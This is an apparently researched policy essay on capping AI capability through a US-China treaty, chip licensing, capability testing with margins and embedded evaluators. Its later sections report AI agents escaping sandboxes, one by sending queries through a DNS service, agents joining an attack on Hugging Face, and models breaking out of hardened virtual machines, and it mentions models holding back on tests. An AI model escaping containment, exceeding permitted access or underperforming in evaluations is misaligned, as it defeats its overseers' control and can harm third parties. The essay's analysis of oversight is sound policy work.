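Scher and colleagues set the upper compute limit low to leave room for error, since nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-weight model when it came out in late 2024, would have exceeded the limit, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

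The treaty sets a separate limit on further training of existing models because 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP existed by mid-2025, and people had downloaded many of them. This limit would stop heavy retraining but not ordinary fine-tuning. Assuming the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, post-training DeepSeek's R1 took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, twice the limit. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below even the treaty's threshold for monitoring.

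To get approval for a training run between the two compute thresholds, a developer must submit its training code, give inspectors supervised access to the data, and use only techniques on an approved list. Either country's inspectors can refuse approval. The coalition can also pause a run if the partly trained model shows worrying abilities. It can make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP.

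None of this would work if people could train models in secret, so each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared sites that inspectors can visit, within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction.

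Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any plant they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. This is more practical than it sounds because the industry is concentrated. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them.

The coalition's technical body could revise the limits much faster than California can revise SB 53. In an emergency, its director-general could lower a limit immediately. To last beyond thirty days, the change would need approval from an executive council that at first consists of only the US and China. Either could veto it, so a country that was doing well under the old limit could block every permanent cut.

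### How long the lines would last

The ban line is 100 times the monitoring line. If research continued and the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, a developer could train a model equivalent to one at today's ban line with less than 10^22 FLOP after

T = ln(100) / ln(3) = 4.2 years

Nobody would have to report that run, or declare the 16 H100s that could finish it in about a week at full speed.

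The limit on undeclared clusters erodes in the same way. Today, 16 H100s would need two years at full speed to perform 10^24 operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a developer could get the same result on the same chips in 81 days, using a ninth of the computation.

The margin has already shrunk. The November 2025 draft set the ban line at about a third of DeepSeek-V3's compute. If efficiency has since grown threefold, a developer could now match DeepSeek-V3 with a training run at the line. At that rate, the compute needed to match a given model would fall by another factor of three with each further year of negotiation.

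Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as this steady decline. They cite an estimate that the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. A jump of that size on the day the treaty took effect would shorten the 4.2 years to 2.4. An approach to AI that needed few specialised chips could make the treaty's compute limits irrelevant.

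This is why the treaty restricts research. The time until the hundredfold gap closes depends heavily on how far the restrictions slow efficiency growth:

| Yearly efficiency factor | Years until the gap closes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 4.2 |
| 1.5 | 11 |
| 1.2 | 25 |
| 1.1 | 48 |

The restrictions would have to hold efficiency growth to 20% a year for the lines to last 25 years without revision. Imperfect restrictions would still help a lot. Slowing growth from 3 times to 1.5 times a year would add about seven years, far more than making the gap ten times wider would.

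### What researchers could no longer do

The treaty would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose models, on kinds of AI other than machine learning, and on faster AI chips or better ways to make them. A research division would classify this work as either "controlled", which could continue under monitoring, or "banned". Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal.

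The treaty also restricts research on distributed training, which spreads one training run over many sites. Sixty-three clusters of 16 H100s, about a thousand chips in total, could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days if they lost no time communicating over the internet. No single cluster would be large enough to require declaration. The treaty counts clusters that work together as one, but inspectors would have to discover that they were working together.

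To enforce the restrictions, the US and China would interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects, track their employment, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to progress at the frontier. States could plausibly track that many people, but around 70,000 attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may know the basics.

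The draft has a gap around scaffolds, the software built around a model. Its approved list covers only methods that change a model's weights. The draft's commentary says the ban should also cover better inference algorithms, but the article mentions only training methods. PSI proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture by building software around somebody else's model, and it is hard to see how an inspector would tell forbidden software like that from an ordinary business product.

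### Would a compute limit slow discovery by itself?

Researchers need compute to test new algorithms. If a cap on compute slowed their discoveries enough, governments could leave the research itself alone.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett, one of the treaty's four drafters, tested this idea against past discoveries. He catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the original paper and recorded how powerful the researchers' hardware was. Nine of the innovations took almost no computation to test because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of these needed many chips.

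He then asked how many of the 36 would have fitted under various caps. About half would have fitted under a cap set at the compute used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and about half under a cap that limited the researchers' hardware to 8 H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The treaty's compute limits are looser than either of these caps. It allows undeclared clusters of up to 16 H100s, twice his hardware cap. His compute cap also covers all the compute used in a project, whereas the treaty limits single runs. If the treaty didn't also restrict research, a laboratory could run a hundred experiments of just under 10^22 FLOP each without seeking permission.

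The study may understate or overstate how much compute algorithmic innovations need. It leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so each innovation took more compute than the study counts. It also leaves out post-training and everything that closed companies keep secret. But many of the 36 teams probably used more compute than they needed, and researchers under a cap would use it more sparingly.

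The compute used to develop innovations has also been rising, by about 2.5-fold a year among those that took a significant amount. If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and a cap at that level might then slow progress. But researchers may be using more compute partly simply because they have bigger clusters.

#### Innovations that pay off at scale

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) argues that algorithmic innovations differ in value, which a simple count ignores. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago divided innovations into those that help at any scale and those that help mainly in large models, then tested several on a small version of GPT-2 with 165 million weights. Three that help at any scale together gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5. Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, gave no gain in training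 the small one. Published estimates of the Transformer's gain at large scale range from 10 to 50.

Josephson infers that the most important advances take a lot of compute to find and check, so hardware controls should slow them. Davidson had objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is more than most independent researchers can get. It is also more than the treaty would allow outside inspected sites.

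His evidence shows that some innovations are worth more at scale, but it doesn't show that discovering them takes much compute. His best example is the Transformer, yet by Barnett's estimate all the experiments in the original paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/250 of the treaty's monitoring threshold, on one machine with eight chips from 2016. Gundlach and colleagues could also see the Transformer's advantage in very small models, and that it was growing with scale. A compute cap would not have prevented the Transformer's invention, though it might have delayed people in recognizing how valuable it was.

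A rough calculation shows how much this disagreement matters. If efficiency would otherwise triple each year and a cap blocks half of the innovations, all equally valuable, efficiency grows by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, each year, and the hundredfold gap lasts 8.4 years instead of 4.2. If only innovations like Josephson's first three survive and everything like the Transformer is blocked, the gap lasts 12 to 17 years, because the first three's 3.5-fold gain is 24 to 35% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. Four innovations are far too few to give a reliable share, but even 17 years is less than several decades.

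DeepSeek's experience under US export controls fits both views. The company found better methods despite scarce hardware. Its final training run for V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on better chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Chinese researchers as incredibly inventive with far less computing power. But export controls left DeepSeek with far more hardware than the treaty would leave to an undeclared project. The V3 run would take twenty years on 16 chips, and Josephson thinks DeepSeek's main innovations work best at scale.

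On balance, the evidence supports backing the compute ceiling with limits on research. A compute ceiling would probably slow the discovery of better algorithms somewhat, but a government could not rely on that effect to make the ceiling last for decades.

### Which losses governments could reverse

A government that waits may find that it can still introduce some controls later but not others. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett rates how easily governments could undo the developments that would weaken a treaty of this kind:

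| Development | Reversing it |
|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Almost impossible |
| New kinds of AI, or greater gains from inference compute | Almost impossible |
| Training or release of a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| Training methods that work across scattered sites | Difficult |
| Chips that nobody is tracking | Difficult |
| Failure of research restrictions | Difficult |
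| Tampering with monitoring equipment | Possible |
| Governments' refusal to accept inspection | Possible |

Governments can change their policies and, with more trouble, recover hardware, but they can't take back knowledge once it has spread. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building, then moving to the full agreement as support grows. This is politically sensible, but research would continue during the early stages. If those stages lasted three years and algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the ban line would have to be 27 times lower to give the same protection.

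Barnett also argues that governments may lose the option without clear warning, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many or which model will be the first to make research restrictions unworkable. He therefore recommends early action on measures that impose little burden now, such as tracking chips and keeping their manufacture concentrated.

His claim that training is easier to restrain than use matters more for the treaty now than when MIRI drafted it. The treaty lets people keep running existing models, which Scher and colleagues thought acceptable in August 2025 because those models did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing the creation of superintelligence. METR's findings at Anthropic in autumn 2026 make that assumption hard to keep. If existing models can speed up AI research, people could still use them to look for better algorithms after all new training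 stopped, and interviews with human researchers would miss much of that work.

Governments would then have to monitor inference as well, even on small clusters that the treaty currently exempts. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as AI research, or check that chips run only approved models. A treaty signed in 2027 would need those powers from the start, or an agreement to stop using the strongest existing models.

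### Aguirre's limits on total compute and speed

Aguirre's plan addresses part of this problem. Like MIRI, he would cap the total computation that goes into a neural network, but he would also limit how fast a finished AI system may compute. The second limit applies to the whole system, including its connected networks and software, so a team of copies would have to share one allowance. He intends it to address the problem he illustrates with the overwhelmed chief executive.

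Limiting how fast a system works does not limit how much work it can do in total. A system held to a tenth of its normal speed can still do the same work if it runs ten times as long. At that speed, PSI's three-day search for a proof would have taken a month.

For enforcement he relies on the chips themselves. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key with which it can sign messages, so that a regulator knows which chip is answering. Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, describes several controls that this makes possible:

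- The regulator can check a chip's location by timing its reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 300 km away.
- A chip can refuse to connect to chips that are not on an approved list, which limits the size of a cluster.
- A chip can run for a licensed amount of time or computation and then stop until it gets new permission.
- A chip can hold a model below a set speed.

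Each licence could require signatures from several governments, so that no single one controls whether the chips run. If licences lasted a week and a country expelled its inspectors, the others could withhold the next licence, and that country's chips would stop within seven days unless it had found a way around the lock.

The two plans differ most over software. Aguirre sees an advantage in limits that apply mainly to hardware and leave developers fairly free in how they write AI, but governments would have to keep lowering those limits. He also concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent AGI that could seriously disrupt society unless the limit is quite low. To discourage companies from building such systems, he would add strict legal liability, including criminal liability for executives in some cases. MIRI's treaty would restrict research far more so that its compute limit would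 need to be lowered less often.

### Verification tools that exist and tools that don't

Neither plan works if the US and China can't check on each other. Their options are at very different stages of development:

| Tool | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inspectors on site with access to staff and records | Usable now, if governments agree |
| Satellite images, electricity use and chip sales records | Available, but the evidence is indirect |
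| International tracking of new chips from the factory | Feasible with so few suppliers, but only proposed |
| AI chips that prove their location or need a licence | Similar locks exist on phones, but not yet in a form that would stop a government |
| Automatic checks that chips run only permitted work | Prototypes and demonstrations |
| Proof that every copy of a model is gone | Unsolved |

Aguirre is the most optimistic about hardware. He writes that the relevant chips already contain what a first version of his scheme needs, and points out that Apple can lock a stolen phone remotely. Scher and colleagues think current technology probably has flaws that would let chip owners bypass remote monitoring. Until something better exists, they would keep inspectors on site or keep the chips switched off. Their caution seems right, because a state with its own laboratories and unlimited time alone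 with a chip would be harder to stop than a phone thief.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments don't need to wait for better chips. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's AI companies, with permission to read internal messages, code and records of computer use. Many companies already log their employees' screens and keystrokes, so inspectors could use the same systems and search the data with AI. They could check compliance with detailed rules as well as compute totals, for example by finding the largest jobs on a cluster and asking what they were for. No government has tried this with AI, but American and Soviet inspectors counted each other's nuclear warheads by hand.

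One objection is that inspectors would learn their rival's trade secrets. AI Frontiers answers that these secrets are already easy to steal through hacking, bribery or staff who change jobs. This is a fair answer to the commercial concern, but it is less reassuring for a ceiling that has to last, because each government would be collecting the other's best algorithms and could use them in a secret project.

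### The cost to science

The treaty would make some ordinary scientific work illegal. A graduate student who found a way to train language models with half the compute could not publish it, teach it or apply for funding to continue the work. Many projects would also count as both general and specialised AI research, since a better way to train a medical model may well work for other models. Officials would decide such cases, and researchers would probably avoid borderline work. One version of the draft would have governments monitor researchers' whereabouts as well as their employment.

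Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that a compute limit would not last without it. They add that governments would otherwise have to monitor consumer computers, which would be worse for everyone's privacy. Most researchers want a legal job, so ending the funding and publication of restricted work might achieve a lot without harsh punishment. In the 1990s, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, and governments could make AI researchers a similar offer.

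The precedents for the restrictions themselves are less encouraging. The US has kept nuclear weapons research secret by law since 1946, but building a bomb also takes uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to get, whereas an algorithm can be tested on hardware that thousands of organisations own. American controls on cryptography are a closer comparison, and the government largely gave them up in the 1990s. Research restrictions could plausibly slow progress in the open, but it is much more doubtful that they could hold it to 20% a year.

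### Two governments in charge

The treaty would concentrate power in the way Carlsmith worries about. The US and China would decide who may train a mid-sized model anywhere in the coalition, and each could veto changes to the rules. Countries that stayed outside could not buy AI chips. If one of them seemed to be building superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military force. A government could also use the registers of chips and researchers against its critics at home.

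Scher and colleagues answer that the current course is worse. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control to limit abuse. The comparison is a persuasive argument against an unrestrained race but a weaker one against milder limits, which might prevent the worst concentration of power without giving two governments a veto over everyone else's research.

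### Secret projects and sudden withdrawal

A secret programme needs chips, staff and a site. AI Frontiers proposes finding missing chips by comparing manufacturers' sales records with the chips at declared sites. Scher and colleagues would also encourage whistleblowers by offering them and their families asylum, and would allow inspections of suspicious sites at 24 hours' notice.

Small errors in counting chips could still hide a large project. Suppose the world had chips equal to 10 million H100s and auditors lost track of 1%. The missing 100,000, working together at 40% of peak speed, could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours and one of 10^26 in a month. The drafters therefore stress the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share.

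Another weakness is that the US or China could block any surprise inspection of its own territory, because these inspections need the executive council's unanimous approval. Both countries would still have their spies and satellites, and a refusal would itself look suspicious. But a government may hesitate to end the treaty over suspicion alone.

A country could also cheat openly. The treaty leaves existing chips in place to let people keep using current AI, so a government could expel the inspectors and start training the same day. With 100,000 H100s at one declared site, it would have a 10^26 FLOP model within a month. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them could lengthen this to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues think that would cost too much. They expect chips gathered in known places to be easier to disable, and the threat of this to deter cheating.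 It might deter a small country, but bombing a data centre in China or the US could start a nuclear war. For these two members, which matter most, licensed chips would be a far more believable deterrent if engineers could make the locks strong enough.

A government might want to cheat if it fears that stopping would let its rival rush ahead and gain a decisive advantage. Aguirre replies that nobody can win such a race, because a country that saw itself falling fatally behind would attack or sabotage its rival, and if neither side gave way, the AI systems would end up in control. He compares this with the late Cold War, when both superpowers came to accept that neither could win a nuclear war. That argument may well persuade a leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, but one who puts it at 1% and otherwise expects to dominate the world has a strong reason to cheat.

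Erosion makes that temptation stronger every year. If efficiency kept tripling annually, a project that needed 100,000 hidden chips at the start would need about 1,200 four years later. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that somebody is secretly building superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building it themselves.

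## Company limits based on capability tests and outside evaluators

A company can limit its own models at any time, whereas a treaty needs at least two governments to agree. The company can base the limit directly on capability by testing each model and refusing to release or use any that scores too high. Better algorithms and more reinforcement learning then bring the company to its limit sooner, because a good test detects improvement from any source. The limit can still fail if the model improves after the test or the company changes its mind.

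### How a tested limit works

The company first chooses a level of ability that no model may reach, then chooses tests that measure how close a model is to it. The testers try to get the best performance anyone could get from the model. They give it the strongest scaffold they can find and a large token budget, and they fine-tune it to do the task and not to refuse. They compare the result with a threshold somewhat below the forbidden level, which leaves a margin for later gains, and they repeat the tests at set intervals. A model that holds back during a test will score below its real ability, and a margin is a poor remedy because nobody knows how much it held back.

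Companies already run tests like this, mostly for particular dangers. A 2025 technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes how developers could test whether a model helps people with biological weapons. Novices would simulate the main steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and testers would measure how much more often those with access succeed. Some companies have published safety frameworks that name dangerous abilities in advance, such as the ability to help people who have basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction.

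These frameworks treat the named abilities as intolerable only if safeguards are insufficient, so a company that reaches a threshold can add safeguards and continue. They are not quite capability caps, because a cap at expert level would require the company to stop.

### Rules for testing again

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to retest a model after every fourfold rise in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. It also required a test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. The October 2024 version kept the fourfold threshold but lengthened the three-month interval to six months' worth of such gains.

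Only the calendar rule matters for a model already in use, because its training compute stays the same however much its users improve the software around it. The compute rule applies to new models, but it can be slow to trigger a new test. If training runs stay the same size and algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute takes 15 months to rise fourfold. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, it takes about seven months.

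Later frameworks rely more on judgement. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months, so gains in a deployed model should appear in the next report. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for a reassessment when the company significantly changed how it deployed an existing model, such as by releasing the weights, allowing fine-tuning or adding major features. But a customer can write a better scaffold without any change by OpenAI, and it is not obvious that anyone would then have to test the model again.

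### How large the margin must be

The size of the margin follows from three quantities. Let r be how fast a permitted model can improve, in points a year, t the time between tests, in years, and e the largest error the testers expect. If a model scores s, its real ability may be as high as s + e on the day of the test and s + e + rt just before the next one. To keep that below the forbidden level C, the company needs

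s ≤ C − (rt + e)

The margin is therefore rt + e. For r, the best available figure is Ivanov's 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), his estimate of how fast open-weight models improve at constant pretraining loss. With tests every six months and an assumed error of 3 points, the margin is

6.9 × 0.5 + 3 = 6.45, or about 6.5 points

If the forbidden level were 170, the company could approve nothing above 163.5, a margin of 6.5. If the tests and the decision after them took another month, the margin would be 7.0.

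The assumed error is roughly in line with published errors. The upper end of Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval is 1.1 points above the score for OpenAI's o1 and about 1.5 points above the score for o3. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, it is 4.4 points above, which would raise the margin to 7.8. The error grows when models become too capable for the tests. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of how Anthropic uses the index, the score of Claude Mythos Preview is uncertain because most benchmarks are too easy for it. The choice of benchmarks also affects the result.

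Repeating the same tests doesn't average out this error, because a benchmark that overstates a model's capability once will probably do so again. If a company approves 20 models using the upper end of a 90% interval for each, it should expect about one of them to be more capable than its upper estimate.

The rate is less certain than the error. Ivanov's confidence interval goes up to 9.0 points a year. On Anthropic's version of the index, OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than its GPT-4o, a gain of 24 points a year. The two models came out 11 months apart and had almost the same pretraining loss.

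| Time between tests | r = 6.9 | r = 9.0 | r = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.6 points | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 3 months | 4.7 | 5.3 | 9.0 |
| 6 months | 6.5 | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| 12 months | 9.9 | 12.0 | 27.0 |

Frequent tests help guard against a sudden jump in capability, which a regulator would probably not foresee. Testing monthly instead of every six months reduces the gain in scores between tests by only 2.9 points at the ordinary rate of progress, but by 10 points at the rate of 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI finds that the best scores rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and by 14 a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

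If the index rises 14 points a year, a margin of 6.5 points sets a company back about five and a half months. That delay seems acceptable if every company keeps the same margin. But the index is an average, and a model could gain 3 points overall while improving far more at one dangerous skill. A serious limit would need a separate margin for each ability that worries people.

### How long voluntary limits have lasted

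In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. The organisations used it to find and fix flaws in their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June, Anthropic announced the general release of Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

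The restriction kept that class of model from the public for about two months. Anthropic had never promised to stop at that level, and the defenders got a head start, so it would be unfair to call this a broken cap. Epoch AI's review that June, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage at finding them was unclear. The restriction ended well before that lead would have run out, and the public's protection then depended on the safeguards rather than on restricted access.

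OpenAI limited itself by pausing its own work in response to accidents. In July, thousands of its AI agents got out of a sandbox, a test environment meant to be sealed off from the internet, and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped training for two weeks at the end of the month. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was also shifting resources towards safety.

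On 20 September, another OpenAI agent escaped its restrictions. It was supposed to search for information without internet access, but it could still reach the service that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and sent questions to a public chatbot through it. OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026), the company would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own system to look for others.

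The pause did not affect ChatGPT or the public API, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI said it would not restart the affected training run, even though that run already penalised escapes, and would instead begin a new one with more alignment measures. It did not rule out further pauses.

Four weeks later, on 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline test environments and a large effort to break out of them using the company's own strongest models. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and pass messages between tasks that were meant to be isolated. The post also discussed resuming frontier training with stronger defences. By 22 November, OpenAI had an unreleased model with a lower pretraining loss than any model it was selling.

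Both pauses show that a leading company will stop expensive work for a few weeks when something has gone visibly wrong. They are weaker evidence that a company would stop at a capability ceiling. OpenAI had a security hole to fix and could say when it had fixed it, but a company that stops because its model is too capable has nothing to repair, and waiting won't make the model less capable.

Anthropic has made some smaller commitments. 北京商报 reports that after Anthropic's models broke out of test environments, the company moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and suspended non-essential training. At the end of November, it delayed pretraining its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). That delay is too recent to judge.

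### Kaplan's set of measures

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan would base limits on a combination of pretraining loss, a capability index and the speed of AI research. He says the aim is to avoid recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI) without human oversight. This is a narrower aim than keeping every model below expert level.

The list includes the speed of research because an index reflects the work that went into a model and gives little indication of what that model will contribute to the next one. An index also can't identify the cause of a change. When Anthropic's scores began rising faster around Mythos Preview, the company attributed this to human research, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, but METR later attributed most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI.

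A company would have to decide in advance what to do when the measurements disagree. The strict rule is to stop if any of the three crosses its threshold. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, the company would stop needlessly about 14% of the time. Stopping only if all three cross would nearly eliminate false alarms, but o3 would then have passed, because its loss was no better than GPT-4o's. The strict rule seems right for a cap, since the company can investigate a false alarm and resume.

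Someone outside the company also has to check the measurements. Kaplan's post includes a role for independent testers and evaluators who work inside the companies, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). He adds that scrutiny by regulators might deter companies from gaming the metric.

Lifland and colleagues would go further and limit risk directly. In their preferred system, outside assessors estimate how dangerous each company's work is, and the law caps that danger, for example at a 1% existential risk per month. A company could advance by showing that its methods are safe, and companies would have a reason to agree on safer but less efficient algorithms. They concede that such estimates are subjective, which leaves the system vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

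Their example also shows how loose a monthly limit can be. At 1% a month, the risk adds up to 11% over a year and 70% over ten. A ceiling that has to last for years would need a far lower monthly limit, and nobody can currently estimate such small risks with any precision.

### Amodei's proposed law

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to make some of these measures compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of the frontier. The law would let the government block releases and training, and the plan includes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

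The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will hold each new frontier model for 14 days before using it to improve future AI, and that this period could grow.

Anthropic's internal models gained 10.5 index points in the three months to November, which allows a rough estimate of how much the length of the wait matters. At that pace, a 14-day wait leaves the AI doing the company's research about 1.6 points weaker than its newest model. If the longer wait applied to the same step, the difference would be 7 to 10 points. With the nine-month lag that Lifland and colleagues suggest, it would be about 30.

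Outsiders could check fairly easily whether a company waits before using a new model in its research. Under Larsen and Dean's auditing scheme, every entry in a company's computing log records which model ran, so an auditor could search for research jobs that used a model still in its waiting period. But the wait only slows the feedback loop, because each model is eventually used in research. It does not set a level at which development must stop.

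The power to block models could enforce a capability ceiling, depending on the test for using it. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* describes an Anthropic draft bill that Politico obtained in October. The bill would have blocked a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. This test limits harm, not capability, so a model far better than any human expert would pass if the company could persuade officials that its safeguards worked.

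Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes careful developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Until a law exists, he relies on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread because they attract staff and customers. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

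This probably works for practices that set a company back less than losing good engineers would. A binding ceiling sets it back much more. Amodei also admits that the method works best for the company in the lead. A company that stops at a ceiling while others continue soon loses that lead, so its influence over its rivals would shrink the longer it kept its promise.

### Evaluators inside the companies

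Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work within a company for months and see much of what its staff see. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to take them. The terms come from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026):

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff; other evaluators with less access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
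| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each group |
| Publication | No company veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. It wants them to verify safety practices, report incidents and track figures such as how the company divides its compute. But a bank examiner works for an authority that can punish the bank, while METR is a nonprofit. If it found a model above an agreed limit, it could only report this and rely on others to act.

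Limits based on tests benefit from access like this because an outside tester sees only the model and software the company hands over. An insider can find out whether the company is using a better scaffold, whether a stronger model exists and when that model finished training. Outsiders can still catch some problems. In September, Transluce reported evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on the same weekend as the escape. Two months later, Transluce was one of the assessors OpenAI had chosen.

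In its autumn assessment at Anthropic, METR could state its main conclusions freely and say which findings rested on material that Anthropic had removed. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but the redactions prevent them from checking the findings.

Anthropic's reason, that the details could help other developers, is reasonable, because a report that published new training methods would speed up erosion everywhere. But to enforce a ceiling, a regulator needs only the score, the date, the token budget, the kind of scaffold and whether the company had a stronger setup it did not test. Companies could agree never to redact these facts, and competitors would learn little from them beyond how far ahead the company is.

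If a regulator learns a result only when the evaluator publishes it, each month of delay also adds about 0.6 points to the margin at the ordinary rate, so a three-month delay would add 1.7 points. The simplest remedy is to send results to the government at once and publish them later.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, from September 2026, asks how to make evaluators' results useful. A good start would be for the company and its evaluators to write down beforehand which tests they will run and which results would require the company to stop. Otherwise the company can argue about what each result means after seeing it. Having METR at both companies should help, since the same people could apply the same tests, though a team of six can't repeat every important test at two large companies every month.

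### Competition, Washington and models already in use

If only one company keeps to a ceiling, it quickly falls behind. If its rivals gained 10.5 points every three months, a four-week pause would put it about 3 points behind and a six-month halt about 21, almost the difference between GPT-4o and o3. Constantin reports that OpenAI argues for shared rules so that cautious companies are not left behind, and Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt common standards for frontier AI. Over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development.

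This makes a joint limit more plausible than it was a year ago. The first company to reach the limit would still have to stop while the others caught up, and it would want assurance that they would stop too. Embedded evaluators could provide that assurance about the companies that admit them.

American companies often object that stopping would give China the lead. Lifland and colleagues answer that a domestic limit would also slow Chinese developers, who would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. That would delay them but probably not stop them, for the same reasons as with distillation.

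The US government could remove much of the competitive pressure by applying one rule to every American company. Lifland and colleagues think it could do so today with almost no preparation. The government's position so far is mixed. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to embedded evaluation across the industry, and he welcomes the administration's incident hotline with China. But the government has opposed the powers that a capability cap would require. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

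For now, legal pressure comes mainly from the states. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times in testing, The Rupture Brief reports. A court could make carelessness expensive, which might encourage companies to pause longer after accidents, but it would not set a common limit for them.

Models that are already public limit what any of these rules can do. When a hosted model exceeds the limit on a new test, the company can cut its token budget, switch off its tools or withdraw it. Customers who have built products on the model will resist, so the company is more likely to act if its contracts mention these measures from the start. Developers can't restrict or withdraw open-weight models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 in this way. If American companies set a limit below K3's capability level, they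 would have to withdraw their own models above it, while anyone with enough chips could keep running and improving K3.
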